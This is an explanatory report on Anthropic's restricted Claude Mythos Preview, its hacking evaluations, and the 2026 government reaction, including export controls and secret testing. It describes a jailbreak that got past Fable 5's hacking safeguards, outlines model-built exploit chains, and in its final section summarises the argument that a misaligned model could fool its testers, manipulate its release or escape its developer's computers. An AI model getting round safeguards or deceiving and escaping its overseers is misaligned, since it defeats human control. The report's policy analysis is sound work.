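On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Staff had been using it for at least six weeks, and leaked materials had hinted at it about a fortnight before the announcement, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's reason for withholding the model was that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company published a system card and gave the model to selected organisations that build or maintain important software. On the same day, the heads of several of America's largest banks heard about the risk at the Treasury in Washington.

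### What Anthropic announced

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a tool that uses it. A flaw that the software's developers don't know about is called a "zero-day", because they have had no days to fix it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all of them without human steering, and that they included some in every major operating system and web browser.

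The company could describe three examples publicly because the maintainers had already fixed them. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

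For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a document. Once a flaw is fixed and the company releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed since April. This stops Anthropic from adding discoveries to the list afterwards. Until the release, though, readers can't tell whether a claimed flaw is real or whether it is serious.

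Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than forty other organisations. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that support open-source software. After the free credit, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

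On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations were joining the first 50 or so. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and it wanted maintainers of important software to search it for flaws before then. The plan makes sense only if Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models attackers could already use, and if maintainers could fix the flaws before other companies caught up.

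### The simulated network attacks

Britain's AI Security Institute used its own tasks to test the model in April, so Anthropic did not choose what to show. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, covers two kinds of test. In the first, called capture the flag, a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

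Each of these tasks tests one skill, whereas a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps across several machines. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps per run, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

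Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A model whose true rate was anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly finish three times out of ten. Even at a 30% rate, an attacker who could try ten times would usually succeed at least once, but on a real network the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and lead them to block the other nine.

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The testers also gave it access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

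The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. At Anthropic's prices for Glasswing participants, a full run would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discount. A criminal group with a rich target could easily afford that, and could spend more than the institute did.

In April, Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. In May, a newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to the institute's post, as quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

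The rise from three successes to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in total, the newer one would get six or more of them by chance about 18% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded even the faster trend, and that it was unclear whether growth had sped up or ability had made a one-time jump.

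### Counting the flaws

Anthropic reported in a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Outsiders could check very little of this total because the partners were keeping most details private until they had fixed the flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of internet traffic, had found 2,000 flaws in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Its figure is among the most reliable because Mozilla judged the flaws worth fixing.

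Anthropic kept a separate count for the open-source projects, more than a thousand of them, that it had searched itself.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, to 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws, whatever their severity | 1,587 |
| Real flaws of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
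| Fixed | 75 |

Six independent security firms checked most of the 1,752 reports, and Anthropic checked the rest. Of these reports, 165 (about one in ten) described no real flaw, and 493 described a flaw that was less serious than the model had rated it. The model was therefore right about severity in only about six out of ten reports.

Anthropic applied the same rates to the unchecked reports and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. The estimate depends on the checked reports being typical. If the reviewers began with the most promising ones, the true number is lower.

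Only 14% of the serious flaws reported to maintainers had a fix by 22 May. Anthropic said that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, and that its count probably missed some unannounced fixes. But it also acknowledged that its reports had added to the workload of maintainers, many of them volunteers. Several maintainers had asked it to slow down. Some of the 530 reports reached maintainers with only the model's own rating.

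The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared 97 fixes with the ten thousand flaws, which made it seem that fewer than one in a hundred had been repaired. Most of those flaws were in the partners' own code, which they were repairing and reporting on separately. Even so, the open-source figures show that repairs were the slow part of the plan. Anthropic had given maintainers a head start of perhaps a year, but after six weeks many could not keep up.

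### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* the day after the announcement. He wrote that Anthropic had given the model an easier job than a real attacker would face, that free models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only somewhat better than its predecessors. "I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he also took the model as a sign that regulation and computer security needed attention.

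His first reason was that one test had the browser's "sandbox" switched off. A sandbox confines a web page's code so that a flaw in one part of the browser doesn't give an attacker the whole computer. Marcus was right that success without a sandbox is much less alarming. But Anthropic's technical post also described attacks in which the model combined four browser flaws and escaped the sandbox, and his objection doesn't apply to those.

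In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport pointed to a well-known security test on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, and called the gain solid incremental progress. By the same scores, Mythos Preview failed about half as often, 17% of the time instead of 33%. Either way, the scores are little evidence about Anthropic's claim, which concerned finding new flaws, because the test measures how well models reproduce known ones.

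#### Finding the same bugs with small models

Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE offered the most detailed evidence against Anthropic's account. AISLE sells its own AI system for finding flaws, so it gains if customers believe they can do without Mythos. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them free to download.

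One of the flaws was in FreeBSD, another operating system. When a computer connects to share files, FreeBSD copies that computer's credentials into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking that they fit. An attacker can write up to 304 bytes past the end of that space and use them to take over the machine running FreeBSD. All eight models found the error, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

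The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. OpenBSD numbers the data passing through a connection and compares the numbers to track what has arrived. When two of these numbers are about two billion apart, the comparison goes wrong, and an attacker can choose a number that satisfies two contradictory conditions. OpenBSD then tries to use a list entry that no longer exists, and crashes. One of the eight models identified the whole sequence, and another classified the code as safe.

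*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* states that this was easier than what Mythos Preview had done. Fort gave the models the right few lines, while Mythos Preview had to find them in a large program. His question about OpenBSD also told the models to think about how the numbers compare. After a reader questioned the results, Fort showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone. A tool that keeps reporting flaws in repaired code would give maintainers even more useless reports to read.

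The experiment also did not test whether the small models could write a working attack. Fort told them that the full FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes but only 304 were available. Mythos Preview had split its attack across fifteen requests. None of the small models proposed this, though some suggested shorter attacks that Fort found plausible but did not try.

Semgrep, which sells tools for checking code, tried to repeat the discoveries under conditions closer to Anthropic's. It gave several public models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. Most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

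AISLE replied with software that divides a program into pieces and sends each one to a small model. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the software repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone choosing in advance which code to examine. AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw the same way. Together, these experiments suggest that small, cheap models inside well-designed software can find some of what Mythos Preview found, especially familiar kinds of error. They give much less support to The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

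Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in turning a known flaw into a working attack. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, it gained full control in 16 to 18 cases, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Anthropic had supported the test's development, which is a reason for some caution about the result. On most tests of general hacking, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. It was also much cheaper to run, and by May the public could use it.

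#### Panic about the graph

In May METR added Mythos Preview to its graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time. It estimated that length at about sixteen hours of work for a skilled person. Marcus's second article, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to people who read this as a sign that general human-level AI was close. Marcus wrote that the tasks were all in software and that a model that fails half the time is not reliable. METR also publishes a graph for 80% success, on which the figures are much lower.

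He suspected that much of the recent progress came from the tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. These tools help most where a computer can verify the answer, so he expected slower progress elsewhere. He predicted that Mythos Preview would complete fewer than 20%, and perhaps fewer than 10%, of the paid online jobs in the Remote Labor Index test.

These are good arguments against concluding from the graph that AI could soon replace most workers, but they don't make the hacking results less worrying. An attacker can ignore failed attempts, and a computer can easily check whether a break-in worked. By Marcus's own reasoning, hacking should be one of the fields where AI improves fastest.

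Marcus also cited the technology writer Ramez Naam, who found that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on a broad index of AI ability. The blogger thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was well above the trend for Anthropic's own models, but that Naam saw this as Anthropic moving from behind OpenAI to slightly ahead of it. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the comparison meant much.

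#### Was it publicity?

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". A search of cURL with Mythos Preview had found one flaw of low severity, while other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more. But cURL is among the most closely examined programs in the world, and the flaws that were easier to find had already been found with those tools and fixed. The result is therefore a poor guide to what the model would find in a program as large as a browser, and Mozilla's experience with one was very different.

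Critics had made the same charge over GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic had at least as much to gain from attention as OpenAI did then, since partners who began with free credit could become paying customers. But OpenAI was worried about misuse that might happen later, which outsiders could not easily test. Anthropic was describing flaws in other people's software, which the owners could confirm. By 22 May, the owners and the security firms had confirmed well over a thousand of these flaws.

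On the day of the announcement, the developer Simon Willison published a post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The evidence since then mostly supports him about the flaws, but it also supports the sceptics' narrower point that attackers did not need Mythos Preview to find some of them.

### The bank meeting and the first ten days

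Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they invited the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Many bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so gathering them took less effort than the word "summons" implies. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank among the partners Anthropic had named, could not attend.

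Unnamed sources disclosed the meeting two days later. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then confirmed it on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports.

| Date in April | Official reaction | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The Treasury and the Federal Reserve warn American bank chiefs | 0 |
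| 10 | The Bank of Canada discusses the model with Canada's major banks | 3 |
| 15 | The governor of the Bank of England names it as a risk in a speech | 8 |
| 17 | The White House chief of staff meets Anthropic's chief executive | 10 |

The first meeting took place on the day of the announcement, so officials had very likely arranged it beforehand. Anthropic has said that it was already discussing the model with the US government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the bank meeting "undoubtedly" reflected those talks. In 2023 officials had mostly reacted to a chatbot that they and their voters could use. This time they acted on private information from the company, when the public had seen little about the model beyond the leaked materials.

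Bloomberg describes the meeting as a warning and does not mention anyone running the model there. Semafor reported that the Treasury was still asking for access the following week so that it could look for weaknesses. So Bessent was warning of a risk that his department had not been able to measure with the model itself. The warning may still have been right, and asking banks to check their defences does little harm if it was not. Semafor also reported that some people feared a "hacking superweapon" that could destabilise the financial system, but the AI Security Institute, which had run the tests, was much more careful in its claims.

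Hassett spoke of "a sense of urgency" and said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model until officials had "figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned talks with the government but no such agreement. It said it would have to develop better safeguards before releasing similar models more widely.

In Britain, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, raised the model in a speech at Columbia University, and a Bank group that deals with disruption to financial markets called an emergency briefing for company heads. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* reported both steps. Both were quick reactions, but neither placed a new duty on Anthropic. The British government's most useful contribution in those weeks was the AI Security Institute's test, because it gave everyone else a figure that included the failures.

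### Who could use the model

Anthropic decided who received Mythos Preview, and governments learned that their concern about the model did not get them access. In April The Next Web reported that Anthropic planned to give it to some British banks within days. About six weeks after the first concerns, Bailey said that British banks still did not have it. Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that there seemed to be a political hold-up.

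The Federal Reserve waited even longer, reportedly seeking access until mid-July, more than three months after its then chair, Powell, had warned the banks. According to the financial site BankyGate, his successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that the Federal Reserve did not control access and that banks should be able to defend themselves with advanced AI.

Punchbowl News' *Vault* describes a hearing at which Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, asked four federal regulators which large banks had received Claude Mythos Preview, or how many had. They declined to share details. Naming the banks publicly would tell thieves where to look for the model, but the number alone would have been far less useful to them.

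A bank without Mythos Preview could install updates, restrict access to its systems and keep good logs, as the AI Security Institute advised. It could also search its code with public models, which Anthropic said already found large numbers of flaws. But unlike a rival in Project Glasswing, it could not use the stronger model to check its private code. Wider access would have reduced this unfairness, but each new user would also have increased the risk of misuse.

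### The White House and Anthropic

When Anthropic made its announcement, it was fighting the American government in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A judge blocked that order in March, but in the week of the announcement an appeals court declined, for now, to suspend the Pentagon's label.

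On 17 April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the meeting a sign that relations were improving, and The Next Web saw the outline of a deal in which civilian agencies would get Mythos Preview for defence and the government would narrow or drop the label. The model had given the White House a practical reason to talk to a company it had been trying to remove from government computers.

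One unpersuaded administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". This is the publicity objection again, applied to officials instead of customers. The timing makes the suspicion understandable, but Mozilla and the British testers had no part in Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, and their results do not depend on why the company sought the meeting.

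David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had often accused Anthropic of scaring people. This time he said that people should "take this seriously", Fortune (2026) reported before the White House meeting. His concession was notable because he gained nothing by helping the company.

Sacks was more critical in June, on the podcast he hosts with three other investors. According to Shortform's summary (2026), he recalled that Amodei had described the model as a cybersecurity weapon. Anthropic had then, he said, extended access to about 50 companies without consulting officials. He objected in particular to South Korea's SK Telecom, because of its suspected ties to China. Anthropic says it planned the June expansion after working closely with the US government and others for several weeks. Both accounts could be true if officials discussed the programme with Anthropic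 but did not see the list of companies.

If Sacks remembered the word correctly, it helps explain why, in June, the administration issued an executive order on advanced models and used export controls to restrict Anthropic's next models. Officials who hear that a company has built a weapon will want to know who is getting it, and may not want to let the company choose.

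## June to September 2026: governments ask to see models first

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before sharing them with other outsiders. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models. By the end of the month, according to Sam Altman, officials were approving the first users of OpenAI's newest model one by one.

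### An invitation to share models

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to prepare classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, officials and developers were to design a voluntary scheme for sharing those models. A company that joined could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", which the company and officials would choose together.

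The 30 days end when the first chosen partners get the model, and the public may wait much longer, as it did with Mythos Preview. Some news reports left out this distinction and described the period simply as 30 days before release.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, safer critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order also directs the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". In the spring, Anthropic had mostly decided which organisations could use its best model for defence, and few of them were as small as these.

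President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold by computing power and required companies to report their own test results. Trump's order uses measured ability instead and lets the government run the tests. This provides better evidence, but participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if a major developer stays out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details would attract thieves.

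### Fable 5 is withdrawn

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, but has stronger safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Anthropic said at the launch that some jailbreaks, or ways round these safeguards, would probably work. But it said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would open up most of the model's hacking ability.

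Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that the next events began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking ability of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

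At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

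Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff as well as customers abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and disabled both models for everyone, including American security teams.

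### What officials had to go on

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Freifeld, who reported on the letter for Reuters. Lutnick did not describe the jailbreak or any test. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, from Fox Business, cites an unnamed official who said Anthropic had not taken seriously the requests to fix the problem. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the model's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call gave no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

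Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account of the jailbreak. Anthropic says a user asked the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick, according to the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. She was a named expert who had seen the evidence, although Anthropic had chosen to show it to her.

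Amazon demonstrated that a request could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Finding out whether this helped attackers required giving the same task to other models and comparing the results. GPT-5.5 was on sale, so anyone could have started that comparison the same afternoon. If GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. The officials had a stronger case if the jailbreak also produced working attacks, because in the spring Mythos Preview had been far ahead of GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into attacks. Lutnick's letter did not include such a comparison.

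A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Axios' source said only that the government had not objected. If either account is right, officials saw the model before its release, as the new order intended, but this did not prevent a crisis three days after launch. Either their tests missed the jailbreak, or they knew that narrow jailbreaks existed and later changed their minds about the risk.

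They may also have changed their minds about the company. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm, apparently SK Telecom, which Sacks complained about. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This suggests that the jailbreak triggered the decision but was not the only reason for it, which is consistent with Lutnick's letter about foreign military users.

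The decision came about a day after Jassy's call. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that the measure had not been reviewed by other agencies and did not need to be, S&P Global (2026) reported. Treasury and the White House had clearly taken part in the calls, but Kessler's answer means that no formal process required anyone to write down the evidence and let another agency challenge it.

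### Objections from security experts, lawyers and Congress

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. More than 80 security experts had signed by 14 June, and two days later Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150. According to SC Media, they argued that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the jailbreak had only allowed the model to review code for security. The signatories said that GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and the free Chinese model Kimi had similar abilities.

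Stamos overstated the case when he told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research", because the letter covered two models and defenders could still use the rest. But his worry about incentives is reasonable. Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws, so a company that expects to lose any product that finds them will train its next model to refuse both.

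Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited applies to military-intelligence users from certain countries, while his letter covered almost every foreigner. The rules also define an export inside the United States as the "release" of technology. A person who uses Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

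The government could reply that access does give away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on millions of Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay's counterexample is object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it, yet the rules do not treat giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. A legal-technology company sued on 23 June.

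The executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licences, but this did not help Anthropic because Lutnick relied on a separate export statute. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would now have to go through the administration. Another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

Two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked who had tested the model, whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June. According to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, Senator Angus King was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's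 known hostility to the company. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, thought officials were right to treat hacking by AI as a security issue but did not want them to disadvantage American defenders.

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who had written to Lutnick, introduced a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports. Regular audits would give officials evidence to consult before the next urgent phone call. Trahan's office announced the bill as the FRONTIER Act and quoted another sponsor, Representative Houchin, who said that an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

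Anthropic said in its statement that officials should have the power to block a release under a law with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts". But it objected to losing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

### The reversal and the GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the ban. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick said suitable safeguards were now in place. The letter kept the controls on Fable 5, but the department lifted them four days later. The public was without Fable 5 for about eighteen days. Tech Policy Press thought the second letter did little to resolve the deeper questions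 about using export controls in this way.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. About twenty customers reportedly received the preview. A source told CNN's Gold that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI released the models to the public thirteen days later, on 9 July.

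Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted by The National, that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. According to a memo obtained by The Information, Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". If the memo is accurate, officials could refuse customers as well as learn their names. TechCentral reported that Altman publicly called thorough safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

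OpenAI had shown the government the model's capabilities before the announcement, but the government's new scheme for testing models did not exist yet. Gold found that companies were unsure which part of the government was in charge, because the White House had made the request to OpenAI while the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic. On 8 July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

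The London newspaper City AM reported that the US had asked for its agencies to test new models before the UK's AI Security Institute does. If American testers took up to 30 days and published nothing, other governments and the public would wait longer for figures like those the British institute had published on Mythos Preview.

### The framework nobody outside can read

Officials met several companies in Washington on 4 August to go through the draft testing scheme. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that evening that the White House had no plans to publish it and would give the details only to a select group of companies that might take part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) noted that excluded companies may not join a voluntary scheme they know so little about. Officials also told the companies they met that they were planning a public event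 to promote the scheme.

The White House finished the framework in August and kept it confidential. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that no one was required to publish the results of a review or say which companies had taken part. OpenAI had submitted its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for review.

| Measure | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | The government published the full text |
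| Export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Anthropic announced it; Bloomberg published the letter four days later |
| Partial reversal, 26 June | Anthropic announced it, and Axios quoted the letter |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI announced them |
| Testing framework, August | Reporters described it; the text stayed confidential |

After the order, the public heard about each measure mainly from the companies it affected or from leaks. Those companies have their own reasons to describe a restriction as harsh or a model as safe.

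Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. The columnist, Reed, argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there isn't much of a test to hide. He thinks the real purpose is to give the government a head start, which is worth keeping private because it could help with the government's own hacking and defence. This is a coherent reason for secrecy, but a scheme to give the government a head start is different from one that tells the public whether a model is safe.

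Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects that outsiders can't judge the testers without knowing the criteria, the companies or the trusted partners. It says people may suspect favouritism when a model passes and a political grudge when one fails. The article accepts that officials should hide details useful to attackers, but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework. The letter also conceded that some parts might have to stay secret.

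Officials could publish the method and scores of a hacking test while keeping its questions secret, as ARC Prize did when it tested o3. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, as of early November, the White House's cyber office was still refusing to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit.

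On 30 September, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. AFP reported the decision under the headline *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Within six months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each announced a leading model that most people could not use.

### Does a delay help defenders?

The main argument for these restrictions is that defenders need time to repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic made the same argument for Project Glasswing. At the pace open-source maintainers managed in the spring, most of the reported flaws would still be unfixed after a 30-day head start. A short delay mostly helps organisations that can already repair software quickly, such as Mozilla, unless the order's new clearinghouse for software flaws speeds up everyone else.

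The export control took Mythos 5 away from everyone for two weeks, including its approved users, so it gave defenders no such head start. The GPT-5.6 preview was closer to the theory, since some partners had access to the model thirteen days before the public did. OpenAI still complained that such a process "keeps the best tools" from many defenders and international partners.

OpenAI has argued for years that companies should release increasingly capable models gradually, so that people can get used to each one and correct mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI has a financial interest in this argument because it earns money from releases. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from the AI Futures Project, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. The group's members take risk seriously, and it is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control.

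According to the note, an unreleased model that staff use for AI research could build a more capable successor. If the first model has goals its developers didn't intend, or secretly serves a few people, it can pass on those goals or that loyalty. Testing the successor just before public release would then be too late, because a model capable of taking over might fool its testers, manipulate the decision to release it, or escape from the company's computers. Delaying the release prevents none of this and keeps outsiders ignorant for longer. The author therefore tentatively recommends that governments and companies not delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

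On this view, public access also lets more people discover what the models can do, gives outside researchers better systems to study, and makes power less concentrated in a few companies. The author thinks sharing a model with selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, loses most of these benefits. The note also criticises some popular safety policies on the same grounds. For example, the report that California's SB 53 requires at release could delay the release but not the company's own use of the model.

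The author concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse over the next few weeks or months, and that the trade-off may be real for future models that could help with biological weapons. The author considers the most serious objection to be that rivals could distil a released model or use it to speed up their own research, which would bring dangerous systems closer and leave the leader less room for caution. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this, but is far from confident. Another objection is that a delay might be a first step towards slowing development itself.

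Much of the argument depends on whether AI systems will soon do most AI research with little human supervision. If so, the decisions that matter will come during internal use, and a government that watches only releases will miss them. Otherwise, the note's point about public awareness is still good, but misuse by ordinary criminals becomes a larger share of the total risk and short delays look more sensible.

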